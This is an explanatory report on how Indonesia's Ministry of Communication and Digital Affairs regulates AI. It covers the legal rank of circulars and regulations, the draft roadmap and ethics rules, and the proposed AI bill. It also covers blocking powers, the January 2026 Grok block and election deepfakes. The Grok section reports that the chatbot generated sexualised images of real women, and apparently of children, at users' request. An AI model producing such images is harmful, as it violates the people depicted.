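# Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs and the Regulation of AI

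## The ministry and the legal force of what it issues

Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, or Komdigi (from *Kementerian Komunikasi dan Digital*), was called the Ministry of Communication and Informatics, or Kominfo, until October 2024. It regulates online platforms, telecommunications and personal data, and leads the government's work on artificial intelligence. Indonesia has no statute on AI. The ministry has relied on ethical guidance and general laws about electronic services and data, while drafting presidential regulations that would set a national AI roadmap and ethics rules.

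How far any of this binds a company depends on the kind of document it appears in. Indonesian law ranks official rules. Only some of the documents a minister signs carry penalties, but press reports often use "regulation" for those with and without them.

### From Kominfo to Komdigi

President Prabowo Subianto renamed the ministry on 21 October 2024, the day after he took office. Presidential Regulation 139 of 2024, which set out his cabinet, left the ministry's duties unchanged for the time being. It also placed the ministry under the coordinating minister for political and security affairs, along with the police, the armed forces and the foreign ministry. The industry and trade ministries answer to the coordinating minister for the economy.

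Presidential Regulation 174 of 2024 set out the new duties on 5 November, replacing the 2023 regulation on Kominfo. It gives the ministry six fields of policy: digital infrastructure, government technology, the digital ecosystem, supervision of the digital space, personal data protection, and public communication and media. The regulation does not mention AI. The ministry's claim to lead on AI rests on its general responsibility for digital policy and on how it has organised its own staff.

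Three ministers have shaped that claim. Johnny Plate, in office from 2019 until his arrest in a corruption case in May 2023, issued no significant rule on AI. But the 2020 ministerial regulation on private online services and the 2022 Personal Data Protection Law (PDP Law) date from his term, and both now apply to AI companies. Budi Arie Setiadi, minister from July 2023, signed a circular letter on AI ethics that December. Meutya Hafid, a former television journalist who had chaired Commission I, the parliamentary committee that oversees the ministry, took over in October 2024 and has pushed for presidential regulations. In June 2026 she announced that her ministry had sent a draft to the State Secretariat, according to *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology* (2026), from the state news agency Antara. The ethics rules and the roadmap were still in preparation four months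 later, according to Liputan6's *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (2026).

Nezar Patria became deputy minister under Budi Arie in July 2023 and kept the post when the ministry changed its name. A deputy minister helps the minister make policy and coordinates work across the ministry's departments, but cannot issue rules on his own authority. Nezar's frequent statements on AI therefore indicate the ministry's thinking but are not legally binding.

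### The units that handle AI

Five directorates general carry out most of the ministry's work, and two of them are relevant to AI regulation. The Directorate General of Digital Ecosystem, headed by Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, drafts AI policy. The Directorate General of Digital Space Supervision deals with online content and the companies that carry it. Under Kominfo, a single Directorate General of Informatics Applications handled most of both jobs.

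Komdigi's Ministerial Regulation 1 of 2025, on the ministry's internal organisation, creates a Directorate of Artificial Intelligence and New Technology Ecosystems within the Directorate General of Digital Ecosystem. The new directorate prepares policy on AI development, the business climate, technical standards, the digitalisation of priority sectors and trials in closed test environments. It also carries out monitoring and evaluation, but its listed functions do not include imposing sanctions. The directorate general's enforcement arm covers postal services, telecommunications and broadcasting, not AI.

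Digital Space Supervision is responsible for penalties for online services. One of its directorates registers private electronic system operators, the legal term for anyone who runs a digital service used in Indonesia, including AI services. The Directorate of Digital Space Control monitors platforms and content, takes public complaints and imposes administrative sanctions. The Directorate of Digital Investigation handles suspected crimes under the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (ITE Law), the main statute on online activity, and runs a forensic laboratory.

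So the officials who write AI policy have a mandate that leans towards promoting AI, and they depend on colleagues in other parts of the ministry for enforcement. Abdullah described the draft rules in keeping with that mandate, telling an audience in Jakarta in June 2026 that "This is not about compliance, it is an enabler," as Antara reported. He cited a study which found that about 80 percent of Indonesians had used AI but that its contribution to productivity was only around 13 percent.

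### The ranks of Indonesian rules

Law 12 of 2011 on the making of legislation ranks the country's legal instruments. The constitution comes first, followed by decrees of the People's Consultative Assembly and then statutes. The table lists the five instruments that matter for AI policy, from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Penalties it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
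| Statute (*undang-undang*) | The House of Representatives and the president jointly | Everyone within its scope | Criminal and administrative |
| Government regulation (*peraturan pemerintah*) | The president, to carry out a statute | Everyone whom the statute covers | Administrative only |
| Presidential regulation (*peraturan presiden*) | The president, to carry out a higher rule or to exercise executive power | Mostly ministries and agencies; the public too if its terms say so | Administrative only |
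| Ministerial regulation (*peraturan menteri*) | A minister, on the order of a higher rule or within the minister's authority | Companies and people in the minister's field | Administrative, within the limits of the higher rule |
| Circular letter (*surat edaran*) | A minister | Officials under the minister; for companies it is advice | None of its own |

The sharpest line runs below the first row. Article 15 of the 2011 law allows criminal provisions only in statutes and in the regulations of provinces, regencies and cities. At national level, then, nobody can go to prison for breaking a rule that exists only in a government, presidential or ministerial regulation. (In an emergency the president can issue a regulation with the force of a statute, which lapses unless the House approves it.)

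The other important distinction is between the circular letter and everything above it. Indonesian lawyers usually class circulars as "policy rules", which state how an authority wants things done, rather than as legislation. The ministry's own organisational rules also treat "legislation" and "policy rules" as separate categories of work for its Legal Bureau.

In practice, people blur the distinction between guidance and enforceable rules. Ahmad Budiman, an analyst in parliament's research service, writes that the 2023 circular on AI ethics gives operators a duty to guarantee transparency about data, automated decisions and risks (Budiman, in *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia* (2026)). The word "duty" overstates the circular's force, because no official can enforce it by citing the circular alone. Budiman himself calls for tighter rules and supervision,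 and for a roadmap in the form of a presidential regulation.

### One duty in five kinds of rule

Suppose the government wants a label on every AI-generated video, and a company whose app turns written prompts into clips ignores the requirement.

If the duty to label appears only in a circular letter, officials can write to the company, call in its managers and complain in public, but they cannot fine it for omitting the label. If a clip amounts to fraud or defamation, the authorities can act under the statute on that offence, as they could have done without the circular. Someone harmed by the clip might also sue under Article 1365 of the Civil Code, the general provision on unlawful acts, and offer the circular as evidence of how a careful operator behaves, though a judge need not accept it.

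If the same label requirement is written into a ministerial regulation, the Directorate of Digital Space Control has a basis for enforcing it, provided that a higher rule gives the minister authority over the matter. The most likely source of that authority is Government Regulation 71 of 2019 on electronic systems, which allows warnings, fines and, ultimately, the blocking of a service. The company can ask the Supreme Court, which reviews rules below the rank of statute, to strike out the requirement on the ground that the minister went further than the higher rule permits.

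A presidential regulation on AI would probably direct government bodies first. It might instruct Komdigi to write a labelling standard and other ministries to apply it in their sectors, in which case a company would face no penalty until the follow-up rule was issued. But presidential regulations can also apply directly to the public. In February 2021, President Joko Widodo amended the regulation on COVID-19 vaccination so that people who refused the vaccine could lose social assistance or be fined. Whether an AI regulation would impose penalties directly depends on what its drafters include and whether they can cite a statute that supports the penalty.

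A government regulation is a firmer legal basis for a fine because it exists to carry out a statute. For the same reason, its drafters would have to tie the labelling requirement to something already in the ITE Law, such as the obligation to run a reliable and secure electronic system, or to the PDP Law where a clip uses a real person's face. They could then set out the warnings, fines and restrictions that follow if the company does nothing.

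Only a statute could make omitting the label a crime in itself. Police or the ministry's investigators could then build a case, and a court could punish the company or the managers responsible. The House could also set the size of administrative fines and decide which agency collects them, so Komdigi would no longer have to rely on a broad reading of a general law.

The weaker instruments are attractive largely because they are quick to issue. A minister can sign a circular in days, whereas an AI bill would have to be added to the legislative programme and passed by the House, where members of Commission I now want such a bill. Nezar Patria also made a substantive case for waiting in October 2026, arguing that "we need to map out these developments comprehensively first" so that regulation would not become too heavy (Antara, *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare*,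 2026). The drawback of waiting is that, for now, the ministry has to rely on the ITE and PDP laws, which parliament did not design with AI in mind.

### Who else holds part of AI policy

Komdigi does not control all the bodies that work on AI policy. Indonesia's first national AI strategy, *Stranas KA*, came in 2020 from a technology agency that has since become part of BRIN, the National Research and Innovation Agency. BRIN researches AI and advises on it. KORIKA, an association of researchers, companies and officials, grew out of the same strategy and promotes its goals. It has no public powers, so its influence comes from its members and from taking part in consultations.

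Bappenas, the national planning ministry, writes the five-year development plan on which ministries base their programmes and budgets. An AI project that needs state funds must be included in that plan, so a Komdigi roadmap without matching entries there would remain largely aspirational.

The ministry's responsibilities are less clearly separated from those of BSSN, the National Cyber and Crypto Agency, which sets security standards and responds to attacks on networks. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can attack systems as well as run on them, so they concern both bodies. CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reports that the ministry is preparing rules and that Nezar Patria has responded to the new risk by pointing to joint work with BSSN. Any such rules will need both bodies, because the ministry's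 mandate covers the services and BSSN's covers their security.

### Finance as a test of the division

OJK, the Financial Services Authority, is the only body on this list that can penalise companies in its own sector. It supervises banks, insurers and financial technology firms, issues binding regulations, and can fine firms or revoke their licences. On AI, it too began with guidance. In late 2023, at about the time of the ministry's circular, OJK and the industry's associations published a code of ethics for AI in financial technology. OJK has since revised the code. OJK official Hasan Fawzi said the new version covers generative AI and strengthens the principles on consumer protection and on the reliability of models and data (Antara, 2025).

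On 29 April 2025, OJK issued banks a separate document, which its press release (OJK, 2025) calls a *panduan*, or guide. It goes well beyond a list of values, with chapters on risk management, implementation, supervision and audit, according to PwC's *Digital Trust Newsflash* (2025). The guide also draws on OJK's earlier AI guideline, the ministry's circular and foreign models such as the European Union's AI Act. A bank can therefore take its general principles from the ministry and use OJK's guide to put them into practice.

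OJK's *Artificial Intelligence Governance for Indonesian Banks* (2025), the notice that announced the guide, presents it as a complement to existing instruments. These include OJK's 2022 regulation on information technology in commercial banks, which has more legal force than the guide. The regulation's preamble explains that banks must strengthen their governance of technology because it can increase their exposure to risk (OJK, 2022). For this purpose, an AI system is information technology like any other.

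Suppose a bank's AI model wrongly rejects thousands of loan applicants because nobody tested it. Even though the bank ignored the ministry's circular and OJK's guide, neither document carries a penalty. If the failure also shows that the bank has poor control of its technology, OJK can act under the 2022 regulation. If the bank mishandled the applicants' data, the PDP Law also applies, which falls within Komdigi's field.

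The overlap is more of a burden for a lending app, which needs a licence from OJK, must register with Komdigi as an electronic system operator, and has two sets of AI principles to read, both covering transparency and accountability. In his October remarks, Nezar Patria warned that an AI agent with authority to act for a bank could cause "fatal consequences" if it made an error, though that risk is a matter for OJK's supervisors before his ministry.

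Budiman notes that Abdullah has argued the national roadmap should align rules across sectors. A presidential regulation could do that for ministries, which answer to the president. OJK is independent by statute, so it would probably have to issue its own rule before its supervisors could penalise a bank for departing from the roadmap.

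## Ethical guidance, the national roadmap and the question of an AI law

Indonesian officials and newspapers use "AI regulation" to mean four things: a national strategy, ethical guidance, a roadmap with legal force, and a statute. The government has published a strategy and ethical guidance. It has drafted a roadmap and a set of ethics rules as presidential regulations, and both are waiting for President Prabowo's signature. The statute is so far only a proposal in parliament.

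| Kind of document | Indonesian version | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Stranas KA, 2020 | Published | None directly |
| Ethical guidance | Circular Letter 9 of 2023 | In use | Advice, with no penalty of its own |
| Roadmap and ethics rules with legal force | Two draft presidential regulations | No signature announced | Mostly indirect, through ministries |
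| Statute | AI bill | Proposed for the 2027 legislative programme | Could include fines and criminal penalties |

### The 2020 strategy

BPPT, the technology agency that later became part of BRIN, launched Stranas KA, the national AI strategy, in August 2020. BPPT led the work, and Kominfo and other ministries contributed. The strategy is not binding on ministries. It runs to 2045, the centenary of independence, and has five priority sectors: health services, bureaucratic reform, education and research, food security, and mobility and smart cities.

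Nandini, a legal drafter at Komdigi, explains in *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial* that the government needed a new roadmap because AI had changed so fast since 2020, especially with the arrival of generative AI.

### Circular Letter 9 of 2023

Budi Arie Setiadi signed the circular on 19 December 2023 and presented it three days later, according to VOI's *Kominfo Officially Issues Ministerial Circular On Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2023). He addressed it to public and private electronic system operators, which include almost any organisation with a website or an app, and to companies whose registered business is AI programming (code 62015 in the national classification of business activities). The main requirement, according to *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a client note by the law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, is that those that do AI programming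 should write and apply internal guidelines on AI ethics.

Those guidelines should reflect nine values: inclusivity, humanity, security, accessibility, transparency, credibility and accountability, personal data protection, sustainable development and the environment, and intellectual property. InfoKomputer's *Usai SE Etika AI Terbit, Kominfo Siapkan Regulasi Khusus Atur AI* reproduces the text, most of which is very general. The entries on personal data and intellectual property only refer companies to existing law. Under the transparency entry, companies "can" (*dapat*) tell entitled users how an AI developer handles data, which is much weaker than the duty Budiman found in the circular.

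A second list says operators should protect the public when they use its data, prevent racism, manage risks and crises, and share information about their technology so that users, the ministry and the public can avoid harm. They should also make sure AI does not set policy or make decisions "concerning humanity". Assegaf Hamzah & Partners take this to mean that AI must not be the *sole* decision-maker, which would allow a person to approve a model's recommendation, but the word "sole" is not in the text that InfoKomputer reproduced. A hospital that uses AI to rank emergency patients could not tell from the circular whether a doctor's approval is enough.

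One part of this guidance is binding on companies registered under code 62015. As Assegaf Hamzah & Partners point out, a 2021 ministerial regulation already required them to prepare and implement an internal policy on data and AI ethics. That requirement predates the circular and covers far fewer companies, and it does not address the quality of the policy.

The ministry has to rely on other rules to act against a company that ignores the circular, Antara News reported when the circular came out. A senior official told the law firm that one option was Article 40A, which parliament had just added to the ITE Law. It allows the government to order an electronic system operator to adjust its system or take another specific step, in the interest of a fair, accountable, safe and innovative digital ecosystem. For example, if a company had no ethics guidelines and its chatbot gave teenagers dangerous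 advice, the ministry could not penalise it for lacking guidelines. But it could order changes to the chatbot, and the company would break the law by refusing. The article is so broad that the ministry could justify many kinds of orders under it, which makes those orders hard for companies to predict.

Kominfo always presented the circular as temporary. Nandini describes guidance of this kind as a "regulatory shock absorber" for technology that moves faster than lawmaking. VOI's *After The SE, Kominfo Working On AI Regulations That Are Legally Binding* reports that Budi Arie promised to start on binding rules "in the near future" and spoke of taking a law to parliament, which was then heading into the 2024 election. Three years later, the circular is still the ministry's only general AI ethics document in use.

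### From white paper to draft regulations

In August 2025 Komdigi published a white paper on the national AI roadmap, together with an outline of ethics guidelines, and invited public comment on both. In the process, 443 task force members from government, universities and industry took part, according to the lawyers Fitrianggraeni and Putri of the Jakarta firm Anggraeni and Partners.

The ministry turned this material into two draft presidential regulations, one on the roadmap for 2026–2029 and one on AI ethics. Officials sometimes refer to them as a single regulation, which has confused reporting on their progress.

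The roadmap draft is mainly a plan for government. It sets out how ministries and regional governments should adopt AI, especially in the president's priority programmes, according to Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026). Article 9 would create a National AI Coordination Task Force, led by the minister of communication and digital affairs, with members from other ministries, universities, associations and civil society. According to Fitrianggraeni and Putri, the task force would monitor and evaluate the roadmap, keep institutions from issuing overlapping rules, propose solutions to technical problems, and align standards so that government bodies can exchange data securely.

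This would formally place Komdigi above other ministries on AI, which its general mandate for digital policy does not do. But without a budget for other ministries' projects or the power to penalise them, Komdigi would still depend on their cooperation. A presidential regulation cannot replace statutes such as the ITE and PDP laws, so Fitrianggraeni and Putri go too far when they describe the regulation as a single legal basis that replaces fragmented rules.

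Some of the most concrete plans are in a "fast track" programme. The government wants AI systems that predict food prices, screen people for tuberculosis by combining several kinds of medical data, and detect hoaxes. It also wants to use AI in the free-meals programme, Prabowo's $15 billion plan to feed children and others at risk of malnutrition. There, AI would design menus for each region, monitor kitchen hygiene, forecast demand, detect irregularities and use health data to give early warning of emergencies.

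The free meals programme will be a hard place to start. Tens of thousands of children got food poisoning from its meals in 2025, and in June 2026 the government dismissed the programme's head, who was then arrested. Software can flag a kitchen that reports implausible numbers, but it only works if the kitchen provides honest data and an inspector acts on the warning. Derwin Suhartono, a professor of AI at Bina Nusantara University, told Reuters that a structured roadmap could help the government use AI in its programmes, but said of the execution so far that "it's all rhetoric".

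The draft also contains a forecast that AI could raise Indonesia's GDP by 12 percent, or $366 billion, by 2030. The same two figures appeared in a 2020 study of Southeast Asia by the consulting firm Kearney and the Singaporean investor EDBI, two years before ChatGPT. The forecast is therefore of little use for judging what the roadmap would achieve. The dollar figure also implies a GDP of about $3 trillion, whereas Indonesia's GDP in 2024 was about $1.4 trillion, 12 percent of which is roughly $170 billion.

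### The ethics draft

Nandini says the second draft is a response to the lack of national ethical guidelines. It is meant to cover risks to individuals, society and the state, and to make AI safer and more secure. Much of this resembles the circular, but the new document would have the legal rank the circular lacks.

The most specific duty that Reuters found in the ethics draft would require government bodies to report AI-related risks, including misuse of biometric data, intellectual property violations and deepfakes. For example, if a regional government found that officials were using its facial recognition system to follow journalists, it would have to report the misuse.

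Requiring government agencies to report problems with AI could give the ministry information it does not have now. But an agency that reports a problem may be reporting its own mistake, so the duty's effect will depend largely on who receives the reports and what happens to agencies that don't report. The duty would also miss much of what happens in private companies. It would not require a company to tell anyone if it discovered that its image generator was producing sexual deepfakes.

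### Waiting for a signature

The drafts seemed close to completion in mid-2026. On 11 June Meutya Hafid stressed the urgency of specific AI rules, according to Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026). On 22 June Reuters reported that the roadmap was awaiting Prabowo's signature. *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) reports that both drafts had by then gone to the State Secretariat, which prepares documents for the president. On 28 July Nezar Patria announced that ministries had finished their joint review and only presidential approval remained, as summarised in MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026).

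Since then the official language has become vaguer. In September, Nezar said the ethics rules were still being prepared. At the end of October, Antara reported that the government was "formulating" both the roadmap and the ethics guidelines. Either the government has reopened the texts or its officials are describing them loosely. By early December, the government had not announced a signing.

Online shops already have more precise AI duties than most other businesses in Indonesia. Regulation 19 of 2026 on electronic commerce took effect on 8 June, according to the law firm MoFo. Businesses that use AI to generate, display, recommend or promote goods and services must tell consumers they are doing so and ensure that AI-generated information is accurate. E-commerce platforms also need internal AI governance in proportion to the risk, and a way for people to complain about AI-generated information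 or have it corrected.

### What the news-publisher regulation can teach

Indonesia has already tried to govern technology companies by presidential regulation. Joko Widodo signed Presidential Regulation 32 of 2024, on digital platforms and quality journalism, in February 2024, and it took effect six months later. It requires platforms to treat news publishers fairly and cooperate with them, for instance through paid licences, revenue sharing or shared data about readers. A committee set up by the Press Council, the independent body that oversees the press, monitors compliance and helps settle disputes.

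So a presidential regulation can place duties directly on foreign companies, but this one provides for no fines, and the committee can only make recommendations. A publisher that cannot agree on a price with a platform may still end up in arbitration or court. If the AI drafts follow the same model, companies would have duties and a body to answer to, but would face few consequences for refusing to comply.

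It is unclear whether the regulation applies to AI companies. It covers commercial platforms that collect, process, distribute and present news. A search engine that answers questions with AI summaries of news articles probably fits that description. A company that trains a model on newspaper archives but never shows users the articles fits it less well.

At a forum on publishers and AI platforms on 2 December 2026, Nezar Patria proposed reviewing the regulation to make it "relevant again" in light of new technology, according to *Wamenkomdigi Usulkan 4 Langkah Strategis Jaga Keberlanjutan Media di Era AI* (Santosa, 2026). He also wants to work with parliament to revise the Copyright Law so that it protects journalistic work and provides for compensation when others use that work. The second proposal could matter more to AI developers, because a statute could give publishers a right to payment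 that courts can enforce.

### A short plan or a statute

Nezar's main argument for the roadmap is that AI changes too quickly for long-term policy. If the government fixed a policy for ten years, he said in September 2026, "we might not be able to make changes quickly enough" (Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026)). He therefore prefers a medium-term plan that the government can evaluate and adjust. He wants an AI law, but only after the presidential regulation is in operation. That law would have to fit with the ITE and PDP laws and planned cybersecurity legislation. Nandini says the ministry has no plan to amend the ITE Law to cover AI.

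ChatGPT appeared little more than two years into Stranas KA, a twenty-five-year strategy, which supports the point about speed. But Indonesia could have both a short plan and a statute. Parliament could set the main prohibitions, rights and penalties in a law and leave technical standards to regulations that the ministry updates every year.

The Jakarta Post's September editorial, *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026), calls executive orders and administrative decrees alone "fundamentally insufficient" for a technology of such consequence. The legal limits of a presidential regulation support this view, as does a president's power to amend or withdraw one without asking parliament. Heru Sutadi, who follows the telecommunications industry, is more satisfied with Indonesia's policy and considers it broadly in line with global trends, partly because of its attention to risk (Antara News'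 *Indonesia's AI policies align with global trends, observer says* (2026)).

Nezar also wants a statute, so the disagreement is largely about timing. The ministry's record does not help his case for waiting, because Budi Arie made much the same promise in 2023.

### Ethics, consultation and industry influence

Digital rights groups in many countries argue that a company can endorse every principle in a voluntary ethics code without changing what it does, and this objection applies readily to the circular. Soon after the circular was published, Haryanto (2024), in *Clear and timely regulation key to Indonesia's AI ecosystem*, suggested borrowing the risk categories of the European Union's AI Act, which places stricter obligations on more dangerous systems. That would replace the circular's single set of values for all AI systems with rules that are stricter for medical diagnosis, for example,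 than for a photo filter.

The consultation is open to criticism too. The public could comment on the white paper in 2025, but it learned what the roadmap regulation contained from a Reuters report on a draft, after the text had gone to the president's office. Under Indonesia's law on legislation, as amended in 2022, the public has a right to comment on draft rules and should be able to obtain them easily. Comments on a white paper are a poor substitute, because people cannot object to a missing penalty or a vague definition before they see the legal text.

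Wahyudi Djafar, a technology analyst and task force member who wrote parts of the draft, told Reuters that Meta, IBM and Microsoft contributed to it. Governments often consult companies that know the technology, and their involvement does not prove that they weakened the rules. But Indonesia also wants these companies to invest, and Microsoft promised in 2024 to put $1.7 billion into cloud services and AI in the country. Juwita reported in June 2026 that the government was under pressure from large American technology companies, while the drafts set broad principles and sought investment in talent and infrastructure. Publishing the companies' submissions alongside those of civil society groups would let outsiders judge whose advice the ministry had followed.

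### Commission I's bill

On 17 November 2026, Commission I proposed an AI bill for the 2027 Prolegnas, the list of bills that parliament and government plan to take up. Its deputy chair, Dave Laksono, argued that Indonesia was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore, and further behind Europe and the United States (Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*). The comparison is loose because Singapore has long relied more on voluntary frameworks than on a general AI statute.

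Laksono's commission is in no great hurry to take up the AI bill. It is still working on bills on cybersecurity and broadcasting, and it left the House's Legislation Body to decide how urgent the AI bill is. Laksono said it would be acceptable to put the bill on the medium-term legislative list if it could not get onto the annual one.

Bob Hasan, who chairs the Legislation Body, said the bill must have an academic paper (*naskah akademik*) to go on the annual list. Such a paper explains why a law is needed, how it fits with existing law and what it should contain. Without one, Hasan said, the bill belongs on the medium-term list. If Komdigi keeps to Nezar's plan and waits for the presidential regulation to take effect, the House's own experts will probably have to write the paper.

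An AI bill might not become law in 2027 even if it were placed on the annual list. In January 2020 the government submitted the bill that became the PDP Law, and the House passed it in September 2022. An AI bill would also have to settle questions that are largely unaddressed in the current drafts, including which uses of AI to prohibit, who pays when a system causes harm, and whether Komdigi or a new authority should enforce the rules.

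## Binding powers over AI services: blocking, data protection and child safety

On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs inside the social network X. Komdigi relied on its 2020 regulation on private online services, which predates ChatGPT by two years. That regulation and the laws on data protection and child safety give the ministry most of its current power over AI companies.

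### From registration to blocking

The power to block comes from the ITE Law, which bans the distribution of material such as pornography and gambling and requires the government to prevent its spread. Government Regulation 71 of 2019 makes operators responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems and lists the penalties. Kominfo's *Regulation of the Minister of Communication and Informatics Number 5 of 2020* (2020), or Ministerial Regulation 5, sets out the procedures and deadlines.

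A foreign company whose app generates images, for example, must register before Indonesians start using the app, even if the company has no office in the country. It must state on the form what the service does, what personal data it processes and where, how many Indonesian users it has and how much they spend. If the company does not register, the minister can block the app without first issuing a series of warnings.

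In practice the ministry usually writes to unregistered operators before blocking them. In November 2025 it sent letters to 25 of them, including OpenAI for ChatGPT, according to VOI's *Komdigi Sends Letter to 25 Unregistered PSEs in Indonesia*. Two months later Meutya Hafid told Commission I that the ministry had sent 61 such letters and that most recipients, including OpenAI, had since registered (The Star, *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance*, 2026). The ministry had already blocked PayPal, Steam and Yahoo in 2022 for failing to register, according to *Kepmen Kominfo No. 522*, Malichatoen's 2025 paper for the Alliance of Independent Journalists (AJI).

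Once a service is running, members of the public, other ministries, the police and the courts can ask the minister to have content removed. They must supply a screenshot and the exact link. The operator then has 24 hours to comply, or four hours in urgent cases such as terrorism and child pornography. If it misses the deadline, the minister can order internet providers to block the whole service. If the request came from the public, the minister must first consider the operator's reasons, but the regulation omits that step for requests from official bodies.

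This procedure suits a social media post better than an AI model. An image generator's pictures do not exist until a user asks for them, so no one can report a link in advance, and deleting one picture does not prevent the generator from producing another.

The power to fine has a similar gap. Ministerial Regulation 5 allows fines only against operators that host content from users, which clearly includes X but may not include a chatbot that shows each answer to a single person. If it doesn't, the ministry has no sanction under the regulation between a removal order and a block.

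The ministry sends removal orders and calculates fines through SAMAN, an electronic system set up under an October 2024 decree. A one-year pilot covered categories such as pornography, gambling and terrorism, and from 28 October 2025 the system was due to cover all prohibited content, according to Makarim & Taira S.'s *Update on Fines and Content Takedowns for Online Platforms in Indonesia* (2025). An operator can receive three warnings. With the second, it must commit in writing to paying a fine, and ignoring the third can lead to a block, according to Antara's *Kemkomdigi perkuat perlindungan masyarakat di ruang digital lewat SAMAN*. To set the fine, SAMAN multiplies a maximum number of points by six indices, which include the type of content, the size of the business, its compliance record and how widely the content has spread.

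X went through these stages in 2025 over pornography. The ministry first fined it with the second warning, on 20 September. X had neither paid nor replied when the ministry sent the third on 8 October, according to VOI's *Komdigi Sends Third Warning Letter To X For Not Paying Administrative Fines* (2025). The fine was at most Rp78.1 million (less than $5,000), according to the news archive APSN (2025). That sum is trivial for X, whereas a block, which the ministry did not impose, would have affected a network with about 25 million Indonesian accounts.

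Ministerial Regulation 5 also lets ministries demand access to an operator's systems for supervision. The operator has five days to respond and can do so by handing over the results of an inspection or audit. Komdigi could try to use this power to find out how a company had tested its image filters, but it would have to cite a rule that gives it authority to supervise the filters.

### Automated searches

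The ministry searches for material to block without waiting for complaints. In January 2018 it launched AIS, a crawler that searches the web automatically. Reuters (2018) reported that a unit of the state telecommunications company Telkom built the system, which ran on 44 servers, and that the ministry blocked more than 70,000 sites in its first month of use. A ministry official said at the time that the system used machine learning to help prioritise material for officials to remove or filter (APSN (2018)). Freedom House describes an AI crawler called "Cyber Drone 9", apparently another name for the same operation.

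AIS was still in use in March 2023, when the ministry offered to show visiting Southeast Asian officials how it identified political hoaxes (Wardoyo 2023, *MCI Invites ASEAN Delegates to Observe AIS*). Once a crawler has found material, the ministry uses a different system, SAMAN, to tell the platform to remove it and to track whether the platform does.

Most of this work concerns gambling, which made up about three quarters of the 2.7 million items the ministry blocked in 2025. By May 2026 it had blocked about 3.2 million gambling sites and was expanding its AI-based detection, according to Antara's *Indonesia uses AI to crack down on online gambling sites*. Hafid admitted that one site could turn into 75 and disguise itself from crawlers. Crawlers also can't reach private chats, so they would miss a sexual deepfake that someone makes in one and sends to a classmate.

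### The Grok block

Many users asked Grok in public replies on X to undress people in photographs, which made the resulting images unusually visible. Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in late December 2025 and January 2026, according to analyses by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Dataconomy cites. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British group, found sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok, according to Ashri's article in the newspaper Kompas, *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm "Deepfake" di Indonesia* (2026).

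On 7 January Alexander Sabar, the ministry's director general of digital space supervision, said an investigation had initially found that Grok lacked adequate safeguards against making pornography from real photographs of Indonesians, according to Antara News. Three days later Hafid blocked Grok and summoned X to explain. She cited Article 9 of Ministerial Regulation 5, which requires operators to ensure their systems do not contain prohibited content or help to spread it (VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok*).

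Article 9 avoids the problem with links, because the ministry could treat the tool itself as the violation, but it is very broad. Musk called the blocking censorship and pointed out that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT could also put people in bikinis. When Kompas tried this, ChatGPT objected to the request and Gemini accepted it. The scale of the abuse on X was a good reason to treat Grok differently, but Article 9 contains no test of scale, so other companies cannot tell from it how much abuse would get them blocked.

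The block was also incomplete. At 7 a.m. on 12 January, Kompas could still get answers from Grok, both on Grok's website and inside X, although only paying subscribers could use the image tools freely. Ashri's article suggests that the block had not yet reached everyone and that some people were using virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through other countries. Grok was harder to block inside X because internet providers can block a separate website but cannot easily remove one feature from a social network.

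The block was still in force on 26 January. On 1 February Sabar announced that the ministry was conditionally restoring access. Antara News reported that X had promised in a letter to strengthen its technical safeguards, restrict some features, tighten its internal policies and their enforcement, and activate incident-response procedures. Hafid later said that X's representatives had come to Indonesia within days of the block and agreed to change the algorithm and introduce geotagging specific to Indonesia (VOI's *Indonesia Becomes the First Country to Block Grok* (2026)).

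Article 20 of Ministerial Regulation 5 requires an operator to show that the prohibited content is gone before its service is unblocked. In Grok's case, the ministry accepted a plan and said it would test the measures afterwards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Indonesia lets Grok back online under tight supervision*. Sabar threatened a new block if officials found violations, but did not say how many harmful images would trigger it.

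Indonesia's three-week block on Grok helped bring X, which had ignored a fine, into talks. It is hard to tell how much the block contributed, because Malaysia blocked Grok a day later and British, European and Indian authorities were pressing X at the same time.

Blocking Grok could not remove images already shared or stop people from using other tools. Septiaji Eko Nugroho, who chairs the anti-hoax group Mafindo, supported the block but told Kompas that the ministry should extend it to "nudification" apps. University of Florida researchers had identified 19 such apps. Someone with a suitable computer can also run an image model at home, where there is no service to block.

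### Deepfakes in politics

The ministry was much more hesitant during the 2024 election. That January Erwin Aksa, a deputy chair of the Golkar party, posted a fake video in which Suharto, the authoritarian president who died in 2008, urged people to vote for the party's candidates. Millions watched it. Other fakes included a video of President Joko Widodo speaking fluent Mandarin and an audio recording of a party leader scolding the presidential candidate Anies Baswedan.

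Kominfo labelled the Mandarin video as false, and it generally responded to election fakes by publishing corrections and asking platforms to remove the fakes. This approach did not suit the Suharto video, because Aksa had said openly that it was made with AI, it contained neither pornography nor gambling, and the election rules did not ban it. Bawaslu, the election oversight agency, was responsible for supervising campaigns. The minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, also led a volunteer group that had endorsed Prabowo, whom Golkar supported, so any decision about campaign material would have looked partisan.

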